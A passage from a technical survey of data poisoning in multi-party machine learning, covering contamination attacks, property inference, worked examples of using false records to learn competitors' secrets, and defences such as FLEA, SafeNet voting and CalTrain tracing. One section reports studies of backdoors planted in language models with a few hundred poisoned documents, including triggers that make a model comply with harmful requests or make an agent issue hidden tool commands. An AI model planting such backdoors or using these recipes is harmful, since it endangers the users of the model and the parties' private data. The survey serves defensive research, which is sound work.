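According to the same reviewer, the authors replied that their guarantees hold when the game between the two networks converges. The reviewer was not fully satisfied, because convergence depended in practice on the choice of c, and asked for a fuller discussion. Another reviewer asked whether c needs tuning and how much contamination the method can withstand. The label-only example suggests that convergence isn't the main difficulty. In that example, the predictor has nothing to learn, so the game converges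 immediately to the state the guarantee describes, but the model is still contaminated.

The closest later test is of domain adaptation, not the 2018 defence itself. In *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021), Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues added mislabelled images to the labelled training data of several methods, including DANN. The number of added images was 10% of the size of the unlabelled dataset. For digits, they gave each added image the label of the next digit, so a one was labelled as a two. The added images came either from the labelled source data or from the unlabelled target data, on which the model would later have to work. The table shows DANN's accuracy on the target. MNIST, MNIST-M, USPS and SVHN are collections of digit images.

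| Labelled source → target | No false images | False images from the labelled source | False images from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → MNIST | 78.1% | 70.3% | 1.5% |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 76.2% | 70.0% | 0.5% |
| MNIST → USPS | 92.2% | 93.4% | 1.0% |
| USPS → MNIST | 92.7% | 92.1% | 5.8% |

False images from the target ruined the model because they were the only labelled images that resembled the target's data. The model learned to treat the target's ones as twos. The adversary did not prevent this because it checks only whether the two sources look alike overall, which they do if the target's ones match the other source's twos.

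Honest parties in joint training are better protected than this, because they supply correct labels for their own records. Their case is closer to the third column, where correct labels for similar images far outnumbered the false ones and accuracy fell by at most eight points. Mehra and colleagues found larger losses on a set of office photographs when there were about as many false images as correct ones. On one task, accuracy with DANN fell from 64.7% to 44.3%. But all of these figures are averages over the whole target, and a dishonest bank needs to change predictions for only one group, which may have few honest records.

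## What else a dishonest participant can do: attacks published since 2019

The contamination attack of 2018 requires false records. Later research describes dishonest parties that submit only plausible, correctly labelled records, or that alter nothing and study the finished model. A party can also damage the model to learn about the others' data. An oblivious enclave that works as intended helps against attacks that depend on watching the model while it trains, but not against the rest, which require only the right to submit data and use the finished model.

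### Bias from correctly labelled records

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much a dishonest party can achieve against any training method at all, including one with built-in defences. They consider a bad property of the finished model, such as rejecting a particular applicant, which honest training produces with some probability μ. This probability exists because the model depends on which records the parties happen to hold. An attacker that controls k of the m parties can raise it to about

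μ^(1 − p·k/m).

The number p, between 0 and 1, limits how far the attacker's data can depart from honest data. The attacker can choose every record of the parties it controls if p = 1, and roughly a tenth of them if p = 0.1.

An example explains the exponent. Suppose the bad property appears only if the files of all ten parties contain a certain pattern, and each file has a 63% chance of containing it. The chance that all ten do is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. An attacker who controls five parties can put the pattern in those five files, which raises the chance to 0.63⁵, or about 10%. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the same figures for an attacker with half the parties. No attacker with five parties could do better in this example, so no stronger bound can hold for every training method. The paper's first version, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), claimed a stronger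 bound, under which an attacker with half the parties could raise a 1% error rate on a chosen record to about 50%. The example rules that out, and the published version has the weaker bound.

For ten parties and p = 1, the bound gives these probabilities:

| Without an attack | One dishonest party | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 10% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 20.0% | 31.6% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 61.6% | 70.7% |

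The theorem therefore guarantees a single dishonest bank among ten only a small gain, and none if honest training never produces the bad property. These figures are minimums for every training method, and a particular attack can do much better. The contamination attack did much better with one dishonest party in ten, though it used false labels.

The attacker in the theorem needs no false labels. It draws records from the honest distribution, simulating the rest of the training with each one, until a simulated model has the bad property, and then submits that record. With μ at 1%, choosing the first record takes about 100 simulated runs on average, so the attack would require a lot of computation for a large network. The attack still weakens the case for signed inputs, which Lindell suggested as a remedy for false inputs. A bank with a large customer file could imitate it by choosing which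 genuine customers' records to submit, all with valid signatures.

The theorem also assumes a powerful attacker. The attacker chooses which k parties to corrupt, so the bound may not hold for a particular bank. It can also draw samples from every party's distribution and see what the parties have contributed so far, or at least how the shared model has changed after each round. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend the access to samples by comparing it to cryptography, where security definitions give the attacker everything that might leak.

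An enclave that accepts each file once and releases only the finished model hides the contributions and the intermediate models. A dishonest bank could still run its simulations on made-up records for the other banks, but it couldn't use the theorem to work out how much it would gain.

### An attack that has to follow the weights

Hiding the training matters more against an attacker who wants to make the model useless. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, reduced image networks to the accuracy of random guessing on CIFAR-10, in some cases by poisoning only 1% of the training points. Earlier attacks had done this to neural networks only by sending harmful gradients, as a party can in federated learning. Bouaziz and colleagues instead choose a harmful gradient, then search for an image and a label that produce a similar gradient.

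The attacker knows the model's weights at every step and adds new images to every batch. It doesn't see the other parties' images, but has a set of similar ones. Under the 2016 protocol, it couldn't see the weights, which stay in the enclave's memory, or add records after training has begun. An attacker that broke into that memory could read the weights but would still need a way to insert records. The release policy would also reject a useless joint model.

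### Reading another party's data from the finished model

A party can also harm the others without altering its data. Zhang and colleagues studied two parties that train a joint model on equal amounts of data. One wants to learn a confidential statistic about the other's data, such as the share of its customers with a high income. A competitor could use that figure to plan a marketing campaign.

The attacker trains 100 imitation models, half on invented partner data in which a third of the records have the attribute and half on invented partner data in which two thirds do. It queries every imitation model with the same test records and trains a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart by their answers. It then queries the real joint model with those records and applies the classifier to the answers. The attacker needs no more than 1,000 queries and never sees the model's parameters.

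The table shows how often the attacker chose the right one of the two shares. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Data | Confidential attribute | Attribute used in training | Attribute removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income | 98% | 96% |
| Adult | Gender | 83% | 81% |
| Health insurance records | Number of claims | 75% | 71% |
| Health insurance records | Gender | 61% | 59% |
| Crime statistics | Income | 78% | 60% |

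Removing the attribute before training often made little difference, because other columns carry much of the same information. Occupation and working hours, for instance, are related to gender. In a harder test on the Adult dataset, the attacker had to choose among five possible shares of men and women, from 10% to 90%, and was right between 44% and 59% of the time, against 20% for random guessing.

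The attacker had several advantages in these experiments. It knew the possible answers in advance, and for Adult and the health records it had up to 10,000 similar records of its own, five times as many as the victim contributed. Having only two parties also made the attack easier. If one of two equal parties goes from one third to two thirds, the share in the pooled data changes by about 17 percentage points. With ten parties it changes by only about 3, and the attacker can't easily tell which party caused the change, so Zhang and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker with more parties. But a party that joins an existing group is more exposed, because the others can compare the models from before and after it joined. On Adult, this comparison revealed the newcomer's dominant gender at least 63% of the time.

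Neither an enclave nor MPC prevents leaks through the finished model, including this one. Differential privacy doesn't either, because it protects single records, while a useful model is supposed to learn what is true of the data as a whole. The honest party's model improved by between 0.58% and 5.90% in return, so the smallest gains might not be worth the exposure.

### Corrupting the model in order to read the data

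Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker does not alter its own data, because doing so might damage the model and make the partner distrust the attacker. An attacker willing to take this risk can learn more by choosing false records that make the model's behaviour depend on the secret.

Suppose two banks each contribute 2,000 records to a shared model, which for simplicity uses only employment status. The dishonest bank wants to know whether 33% or 67% of its competitor's customers are self-employed, and it knows that about 20% of self-employed customers default. Without an attack, the model predicts at either percentage that self-employed customers will repay, so the bank can't tell from the predictions which percentage is correct. The dishonest bank now includes in its records 600 invented self-employed customers who all defaulted, and no other self-employed customers.

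| | Competitor has 33% self-employed | Competitor has 67% self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor's self-employed customers | 660 | 1,340 |
| Repaid | 528 | 1,072 |
| Defaulted, including the 600 false records | 732 | 868 |
| Model's prediction for the self-employed | Default | Repay |

The attacker can now answer the question with a single query. The false records make up 30% of the dishonest bank's file and 15% of the pool. If the banks retrain the model every month, the attacker can vary the number of false records and narrow down the share further each time. A real model uses more attributes and changes more gradually, so the answer would be less clear, but the attacker could still compare the model's scores with those of its own imitation models.

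The same approach can expose one person. Suppose a hospital knows the attributes of a patient with an unusual history and wants to find out whether a competitor's file lists this patient as having a certain disease. Similar patients often have the disease, so an ordinary model predicts a high risk whether or not the file includes the patient. The hospital therefore submits a copy of the patient's record with the label "healthy". If the model can fit single records closely, it predicts a risk near zero when the false copy is the only such record, but nearer one half when the competitor's file also lists the patient as ill, because the two labels conflict.

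This combines the two threats that the enclave and the defences against contamination address separately. The hospital learns a diagnosis by falsifying data, without seeing any memory accesses, and it may have no interest in harming the model's users. The release policy offers little protection because it was designed to keep a bad model away from the victims. In the banks' case, the competitor may well end up with its local model, but the attacker only has to obtain the joint model for itself, and it can choose a validation set that favours that model.

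Differential privacy limits the attack on a single patient, because its guarantee holds even when some of the other records are false, but it gives no such protection to the number of self-employed customers.

### Damage to a chosen group

The closest successors of the contamination attack also target a natural group of people. Jagielski and colleagues measure their subpopulation attack by target damage, the increase in the error rate within the group. An attack on fairness instead widens a difference in how the model treats two groups. An attack can score high on one of these measures, target damage, the difference between groups or contamination accuracy, and low on another.

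In the earlier example, contamination raises the number of predicted defaults among 1,500 single men from 165 to 345, and half of the new predictions are correct. Suppose 300 of the men would have defaulted.

| Measure | Change caused by the attack |
|---|---|
| Share of single men predicted to default | 12 percentage points higher |
| Error rate for single men | Unchanged |
| Good customers wrongly rejected | 7.5 points higher |
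| Defaulters wrongly accepted | 30 points lower |

This attack has failed completely as measured by target damage. By the first measure, it has doubled the rate at which the model rejects single men, which widens the gap between them and other customers if the model treats the others as before. The dishonest bank cares mainly about the good customers who are wrongly rejected. A defender that checks only each group's error rate would miss the attack, even if it checked single men.

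An enclave doesn't stop such an attack, but it could compute all four measures without revealing the records to anyone. Somebody would still have to specify the group in advance, and the data used for the check would have to be honestly labeled.

### A fixed number of false documents

Researchers usually measure a poisoning attack by the share of the training set it corrupts. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) note in *UTrace* that stealthy attacks can succeed by corrupting less than 1%. For a large language model, though, even a small share would be a huge amount of text.

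Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly matters for the backdoors they tested. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard training set grew with the model, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a stretch of random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

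The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The pattern also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. But they tested only a few simple backdoors, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

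Three studies from autumn 2026 qualify these results:

- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests survival through later training. With one kind of poisoned text, a backdoor in a model with 4 billion parameters worked 1.1% of the time after initial training, 16.2% after the first later stage and 12.5% after the last. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, it stayed below 4% throughout. Results for the larger model varied widely between runs.
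- *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden commands to its software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test than the earlier one.
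- *Pick Your Poison* (2026) holds the number of poisoned examples fixed and varies which ones the attacker uses. Success ranged from 3% to 80%, so an attacker that chooses its examples well may need fewer than tests with random ones suggest.

The number of poisoned examples required thus depends on the backdoor and on which examples are chosen, but clean data from other parties doesn't seem to weaken the backdoor much. This matters for joint training because a large group had seemed safe when each party supplies only a small part of the pool. The table assumes 2,000 records per party and compares an attack that needs 250 records with one that needs 5% of the pool.

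| Parties | Records in the pool | Share made up by 250 records | Records in 5% of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 1.25% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 0.125% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.0125% | 100,000 |

One party could supply 250 false records in every case, using an eighth of its file, but it could supply 5% of the pool only in the smallest group. The figure of 250 comes from language models trained on long documents, so the number needed for loan applications may be quite different. An enclave doesn't protect against this attack either.

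### Why contamination may still depend on the share

All of these backdoors use a trigger that is absent or nearly absent from clean data, so honest documents can't contradict what the model learns about the trigger, however many there are. A false link between single men and default is different, because honest records contradict it and every honest bank that joins adds more of them.

Suppose the honest parties hold H records of single men, a share r of whom defaulted, and the attacker adds F false defaulters. The share of defaulters among all single men in the training set is then

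(rH + F) / (H + F).

A model that uses no other information predicts default for the group once this share exceeds one half, which requires F > (1 − 2r)H. If the honest data grows tenfold, the attacker therefore needs ten times as many false records. A backdoor corresponds to H = 0, so this condition sets no minimum, and the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the trigger.

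The lack of contrary evidence also makes backdoors harder to notice. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in small image classifiers worked at least 96.7% of the time. On handwritten digits, they changed accuracy on clean images by at most 1.15 percentage points. Flipping labels without a trigger visibly reduced accuracy on clean images. Contamination is closer to label flipping in this respect, although most of its damage falls on one group.

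The difference shrinks when the targeted group is very small. If a bank targets farmers in one remote valley, the honest data may contain only a few dozen of them, and banks from other regions that join later will add none. H then stays the same as the pool grows, and a fixed number of false records could be enough. The experiments on language models don't test this case because they all use triggers.

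## Limiting one party's influence: checks, robust training and votes

In joint training, the server knows which party sent each record, which is an advantage over training on data of unknown origin. If an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of a single dataset, the model's accuracy is limited no matter how large the dataset is. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that this limit disappears if all the corrupted records come from fewer than half of the parties, even when the server doesn't know which parties those are.

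The limit applies again if the server merges the files before checking for corruption. If one party in ten is dishonest, any method that starts from the merged data will, on some learning problems, have at least a one-in-twenty chance of an error above 1.4%, even though a perfect model exists and the parties may have supplied millions of records. An enclave can easily keep the files separate because each party encrypts its file with its own key.

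### Weighting parties by their distance from trusted data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, assume that the server has a small reference dataset T that it trusts. They measure how far a party's file S is from it by the discrepancy,

d(S, T) = max over h of |error of h on S − error of h on T|,

where h ranges over all models of the chosen type. If the discrepancy is small, every model performs about equally well on both datasets, so training on S instead of T does little harm.

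This measure uses the labels, so it can detect the label-only attack that evades the adversarial-training defence. In that example, a model that rejects all single men misclassifies 55% of them in the honest data and none in the dishonest bank's data. If single men are a fifth of all applicants and the banks' data are otherwise alike, the model's error rate differs by 11 percentage points between the two datasets, so the discrepancy is at least 0.11.

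Nobody can try every model, so Konstantinov and Lampert flip the labels in one of the two datasets and train a classifier on both together. A classifier that fits this mixture well is right about one dataset and wrong about the other, which makes it a good candidate for h. The server then chooses a weight αᵢ for each party by minimising

Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ),

where dᵢ is the party's discrepancy, mᵢ is its number of records, and the weights add up to 1. The sum favours parties close to the reference data. The square root grows when the weight rests on only a few records, so it favours using many parties. If λ is very large, each party's weight is proportional to the size of its file, which is ordinary pooling. If λ is close to zero, the nearest party gets all the weight.

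They tested this on animal photographs divided among 59 parties, plus a reference set of 500 images. The tests covered 85 attributes to predict and six kinds of corruption, for 510 combinations. With 50 of the 59 parties corrupt, the weighted model was clearly better than pooling in 468 combinations and clearly worse in none. It was also clearly better than training on the reference data alone in 442. No method can guarantee such results in general without trusted data, because a corrupt majority could agree on a false version of the facts. However, the corruptions were crude, such as blurred images and shuffled labels, and affected a party's whole file, whereas a dishonest bank would alter only the records that serve its purpose.

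Competing banks may also struggle to agree on a reference dataset. Each bank could instead use its own file, which it has reason to trust, and receive a model weighted for its own customers. The server would then train ten models rather than one. For parties that keep their data on their own machines, Konstantinov and Lampert suggest computing the discrepancies there and using SGX to ensure that nobody misreports them. An enclave that already holds all the files can compute them directly.

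### Filtering when no data is trusted

The 2020 method needs no reference data. It trusts a party if its file is close to at least half of the others, measured by discrepancy. As long as most parties are honest, every trusted file must be close to at least one honest file, so including it can't do much harm. If k honest parties have m records each and a share α of all parties is corrupt, the model's error exceeds the best achievable error by at most about

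1/√(km) + α/√m,

leaving out constants and logarithms. This holds for many common types of model. The table assumes 2,000 records per party and a tenth of the parties corrupt. Because of the missing constants, the numbers are useful only for comparison with each other.

| Parties | 1/√(km) | α/√m | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0075 | 0.0022 | 0.0097 |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.0022 | 0.0046 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0022 | 0.0030 |

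An honest party training alone would get 1/√2,000, or 0.0224, so joining the group still helps even though some members cheat. But once α/√m dominates, adding parties stops helping and only larger files improve the guarantee. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that no method can avoid a limit of this kind, although the limit in their proof is lower.

Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) found in *FLEA* that this filter had almost no effect in practice. It removes only parties it can confidently identify as corrupt, which requires more data than most groups have. FLEA ranks the parties instead. It also protects fairness, which makes it directly relevant to contamination.

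The kind of fairness it protects is demographic parity, which requires the model to make favourable predictions for the same share of people in each group. In the bank example, the model would have to reject single men no more often than other customers. This limits contamination accuracy directly, provided that the parties have named single men as a group to protect. But a fairness rule can fail if the training data misrepresents the group, so FLEA filters the data first. It adds two measures to the discrepancy:

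- Disparity is the largest difference, over all models, between the parity gap that a model shows on one file and the gap it shows on the other.
- Disbalance is the difference in the group's share of the two files.

Suppose 15% of each honest bank's customers are single men. If the dishonest bank changes half its records to describe single men, as in the 2018 experiments, their share in its file rises to 57.5%, and the disbalance is 0.425.

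With ten parties, FLEA works as follows.

1. For each pair of parties, it adds up the three measures to get a distance.
2. It lists each party's distances to all ten files, including the zero distance to its own, and takes the sixth smallest as the party's score.
3. It keeps the six parties with the lowest scores and trains on their data.

If four parties collude and submit similar files, each has at most four small distances, including the one to itself. Its sixth smallest distance is therefore to an honest party, so resembling its accomplices doesn't reduce that distance.

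The table shows the worst accuracy and the worst fairness across eleven scenarios. Fairness is 100% minus the gap between men and women in the share of favourable predictions. In one extreme scenario, the attacker replaces every label in its files with the person's group, and in another, equally extreme, it replaces the group with the label. One test divides the Adult dataset among five parties, two of them corrupt, and the other treats the 50 US states and one territory as 51 parties.

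| Method | Adult, 2 of 5 corrupt | Census, 20 of 51 corrupt | Census, 25 of 51 corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling: accuracy / fairness | 66.2% / 77.6% | 71.2% / 73.4% | 58.2% / 73.9% |
| Majority vote | 69.9% / 90.9% | 71.9% / 81.7% | 65.8% / 60.4% |
| FLEA | 70.2% / 97.9% | 75.3% / 99.4% | 74.0% / 94.2% |
| Honest parties only | 70.3% / 98.2% | 75.3% / 99.7% | 75.1% / 99.6% |

FLEA performs almost as well as training on only the honest parties' data, even when nearly half of the parties are corrupt. However, it always discards four parties out of ten, unless the server has a better estimate of how many are corrupt. It also trains two classifiers for every pair of parties. With ten parties, it trains 90 classifiers, each on two parties' data, which is about 18 times the work of training one such classifier on all the data.

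All of these experiments used linear models. A large neural network that can memorise both files could be right about every record in one and wrong about every record in the other, even if both parties are honest. The measured discrepancy would then be close to 1 for every pair, so the server could learn nothing from it. The server could filter with a simple model and train a large one on the remaining data, but the guarantee wouldn't cover the large model.

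Discrepancy and disparity can also miss relabelling in a small group. Discrepancy is a difference in average error, so relabelling a group that makes up 1% of a file changes it by at most 0.01, which may be less than the chance variation between files from honest parties. Disparity gives small groups equal weight but doesn't use the labels.

### Testing the data before training

Parties can also test each other's data before training begins. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) states that the only earlier technique against malicious inputs in MPC was to check ranges, for example that no customer's age is below 0 or above 120. Its system runs standard statistical tests on private data, comparing averages, variances or whole distributions between parties, or between a party and a public distribution.

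Most of the calculation involves only one party's file, so that party does it alone and gives each of the others a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the result is correct without revealing the data. The slower MPC protocol makes only the final comparison. With t parties, the running time grows in proportion to t, whereas doing everything in MPC would take time proportional to t² or t³. For tests of a single attribute, Chang and colleagues measured speed-ups of more than ten times.

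An enclave can read the files and run the tests itself, so it doesn't need this cryptography. But two features of HOLMES would be useful in an enclave too. The parties commit to their files before they learn which tests they face, so a dishonest bank can't adjust its data to pass. A bank that drops out and asks to start again has to use the same file.

HOLMES's other feature is a compact way to test several attributes together. Five attributes with ten possible values each have 100,000 combinations. If a program kept a counter of the people in each combination, it would have to update all 100,000 counters for every record to hide which one changed. HOLMES instead keeps a small number of running totals. For each total, a pseudorandom function assigns every combination a sign, +1 or −1, and each record adds the sign of its combination to the total.

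Suppose there are only two combinations, with expected counts of 2 and 2 and actual counts of 3 and 1. The differences are +1 and −1, and the chi-square test needs the sum of their squares, which is 2. If the random signs assigned to the two combinations agree, the signed differences cancel and their total is 0. If the signs disagree, the total is 2 or −2. The squared total is therefore 0 or 4, with an average of 2, so averaging the squares of several totals estimates the sum. The program updates every total for every record, so its memory accesses are regular.

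These tests can only find differences in the columns they examine. A bank could relabel 100 single men who repaid as defaulters, then relabel 100 other customers who defaulted as having repaid. Each column would still contain the same values in the same numbers, so no test of a single column could detect the change. A test of sex, marital status and label together might, but the parties would have to think of that combination. A file with 20 columns has 1,140 combinations of three, and at the usual 5% threshold, an honest bank would fail about 57 of those tests by chance. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but allow larger manipulations to go undetected.

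Each test also reveals one bit of information, namely whether a party passed. These bits add up over 1,140 tests, and Chang and colleagues leave the resulting loss of privacy as an open problem.

### Giving each party one vote

*SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) limits a dishonest party's influence without having to identify that party. Each party trains a model on its own data and submits it, along with some validation records, to a group of servers that run MPC. The servers discard models with low accuracy on the combined validation records. The remaining models classify each new case by majority vote.

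If the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result is safe against

t = ⌈(a − b)/2⌉ − 1

corrupt parties, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose seven of ten models predict that an applicant will repay and three predict default. If one of the seven changes sides, the vote is 6 to 4 and the applicant still gets the loan. But if the vote was 6 to 4 to begin with, one change makes it a tie.

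| Vote of ten models | Corrupt parties it can withstand |
|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 4 |
| 9 to 1 | 3 |
| 8 to 2 | 2 |
| 7 to 3 | 1 |
| 6 to 4 | 0 |

This guarantee doesn't depend on how the dishonest party trained its model, so it covers even backdoors that no test can detect, which Chaudhari and colleagues note are possible. It also helps when a fixed number of false records can plant a backdoor regardless of the amount of honest data, because those records affect only one model.

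In a test on handwritten digits with 20 parties, one corrupt party could plant a backdoor that worked 100% of the time in the pooled model. With voting, the backdoor never worked, even when nine parties were corrupt. Voting protects less well when the honest models disagree. On clothing images with ten parties, Chaudhari and colleagues let one attacker target the images the models were least sure about. The attack succeeded on 32% of those images with voting and on all of them with pooling.

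Contamination should follow the same pattern. Suppose the dishonest bank's model rejects all single men, and a tie also means rejection. With nine honest banks, the dishonest vote changes the decision only if exactly four honest models reject the applicant. If each honest model independently has a 10% chance of rejecting him, this happens 0.7% of the time. At 40%, it happens 25% of the time. The attack would therefore hardly affect strong applicants, but could still deny loans to many borderline ones.

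Real models don't err independently, since a difficult patient is difficult for all of them. Chaudhari and colleagues' guarantee for overall accuracy assumes independence. It says that the vote will be right with high probability if the number of corrupt parties stays below

m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)),

where m is the number of parties and p is the highest error rate of any honest model. Ten parties whose honest models are wrong at most 20% of the time could tolerate three corrupt members. If their errors tend to coincide, the real number is probably lower. In the census test with 25 of 51 parties corrupt, voting gave worse fairness than pooling, since the 26 honest models had to be almost unanimous to win.

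### What a vote loses by not pooling

Each model in the vote learns from only one party's data. With CIFAR-10 photographs divided among ten parties, the vote was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a single party's model and about 65% for a model trained on the pooled data. The vote recovered most of the benefit of pooling, but each party started from a network that already recognised general image features and trained only its last layer. Without such a start, voting could lose more accuracy relative to pooling.

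The answer was guaranteed to remain correct on only 51.9% of the images if one party was corrupt, and on 39.8% if two were. These are worst-case figures, since they let the attacker choose which parties to corrupt separately for each image, but they show how thin the majorities were.

Voting works well if each party has enough data to train a good model alone, as large banks may have for common kinds of loan, but it works badly for rare cases. If ten hospitals each have three patients with a certain disease, a pooled model has 30 examples, while each local model has only three. If none of the local models has learned to recognise the disease, the vote will produce the wrong diagnosis. Voting may therefore remove much of the hospitals' reason for joining.

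In MPC, voting makes training much faster because each party can train its model locally. Chaudhari and colleagues measured training 39 times faster than for a pooled network in one comparison. Predictions are slower, at 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because every model has to be run. An enclave that applies the 2018 release policy already trains a local model for each party, so voting would need no extra training there. However, the enclave would have to keep all ten models and answer queries instead of releasing a finished model, because each local model is trained on a single party's data and may reveal more about that data than a pooled model would.

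### Differential privacy for a whole party

The differential privacy in Myelin limits the effect of one record. To limit the effect of a whole party, the same condition must hold when D₁ and D₂ differ in one party's entire file. With δ = 0, it requires for any set R of possible results

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D₂) ∈ R].

Let D₂ contain the dishonest bank's true file and D₁ its false one. If the system would reject an applicant with a probability of 10% on the true data, the false file can raise this to at most 27% when ε = 1, because e is about 2.7, and to at most 11% when ε = 0.1. The factors multiply when parties collude, so three of them can raise a probability by a factor of up to e³, or about 20, when ε = 1.

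A system achieves this by adding random noise. In SafeNet, changing one party's model can move one vote from one answer to another. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that adding Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count is enough. The average size of Laplace noise, ignoring the sign, equals its scale, so with ε = 1 each count is wrong by two votes on average, however many parties there are. An error of this size is significant with ten parties but negligible with a thousand.

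The guarantee covers one prediction, and each further prediction reveals a little more about the parties. The simplest way to keep a total of ε = 1 over 100 predictions is to allow each only ε = 0.01, which requires noise of scale 200. The table shows how often the noise would make the wrong answer win when 70% of the models agree on the right one.

| Parties | Vote | One prediction | Each of 100 predictions |
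|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 to 3 | 13.5% | 49.5% |
| 100 | 70 to 30 | below 0.001% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 700 to 300 | below 0.001% | 13.5% |
| 10,000 | 7,000 to 3,000 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

With ten parties, the hundred predictions are little better than coin tosses. More careful accounting would allow somewhat less noise, but not enough to make such a small group practical at this level of privacy.

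Adding noise during training leads to the same problem. Suppose banks want to publish their average default rate. Replacing one of n banks can change the average by at most 1/n, so Laplace noise of scale 1/(nε) is enough. With ε = 1, this noise would typically shift the result by 10 percentage points for ten banks and by 0.02 points for 5,000. The same calculation applies when a training program averages the parties' updates, but at every step and for many parameters at once.

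In a group large enough to tolerate the noise, protecting the whole file also limits what a competitor can learn about a bank's customers overall, such as the share who are self-employed, because the system must behave almost the same if the bank submits a completely different file. For the same reason, the system can't learn much that only one party knows.

### Unusual patients and false records

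Suppose nine hospitals each have 1,000 patients with a certain symptom, and 10% of these patients have a serious disease. A tenth hospital also has 1,000 such patients but reports that 60% of them have the disease. It may be a specialist centre that other doctors send their most worrying cases to, or it may have falsified 500 diagnoses. If the other columns in its file don't explain the difference, the file can be identical in both cases, so any program given only the files must treat an honest specialist centre and a dishonest hospital alike.

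All the defences in this section then wrongly limit what the specialist centre contributes. The centre fails a distribution test, weighting and filtering reduce or remove its influence, and the nine other models outvote its model. SafeNet's accuracy check may exclude it before the vote, and Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that this check can remove owners with unrepresentative data. Party-level differential privacy hides the centre's knowledge along with every other party's.

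A defence can mistake honest differences between hospitals for contamination, even when the hospitals agree on every diagnosis. Suppose 20% of one hospital's patients are elderly and 80% of another's, but patients of the same age have the same risk at both. A model that is wrong about all elderly patients and right about everyone else has an error of 20% at the first hospital and 80% at the second. The discrepancy is therefore at least 0.6, although pooling the hospitals' data would be harmless and probably useful.

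The guarantees therefore assume that honest parties have similar data. Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all honest parties draw their records from the same distribution. Iofinova and colleagues allow some variation, but their theorem requires it to be less than one eighteenth of the smaller group's share of the population. If that group makes up 15%, no honest party's distribution may assign any event a probability more than about 0.8 percentage points from the true one. US states surely differ by more than this, yet the filter worked in the census experiment, so the theorem's limit is probably much stricter than necessary. That result may not extend to parties that differ more than states do, such as a general hospital and a cancer clinic.

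Training a separate model for each party can avoid part of the problem. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a result by Qiao that when honest parties have different kinds of records but label them by the same rule, a server can protect separate models against corruption, but not a single shared model. If each hospital used its own file as the reference data in the 2019 method, the specialist centre would get a model suited to its own patients, and the other nine hospitals would give its file little weight. Nobody would have to decide whether the centre was honest. However, a hospital with few records, which most needs the others' data, would have a poor reference.

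The parties need evidence from outside the files to tell an unusual hospital from a dishonest one. An auditor could check a sample of diagnoses against the original laboratory reports, or the hospitals could record how each patient was referred, which might explain the higher rate. Rose and colleagues argue that input checks and voting can't prevent every poisoning attack, and that a group should also be able to trace a suspicious prediction back to the party responsible once the model is in use.

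## Tracing a corrupted model to a party, and running defences inside an enclave

When a deployed model makes a suspicious mistake, the parties will want to know which party's records caused it, so that they can exclude that party and retrain. They can't inspect each other's records, which are secret. Tracing systems therefore store protected information about the training and search it when somebody reports a mistake.

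### Fingerprints of the training records

*Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system, CalTrain, built on SGX. For each training record, CalTrain stores a fingerprint, the label, the name of the party that supplied the record and a cryptographic digest of the original. The fingerprint is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, which summarises the features that determine the prediction. In a face-recognition network, it was a list of 2,622 numbers.

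An investigation has four steps.

1. The user runs the misclassified input through the model and notes the predicted label and the fingerprint.
2. The database compares this fingerprint with those of all training records that have the same label, and returns the closest ones with their owners' names.
3. The owners hand over the originals of these few records.
4. An investigator checks the digests, so a party can't substitute a harmless record for the one it submitted.

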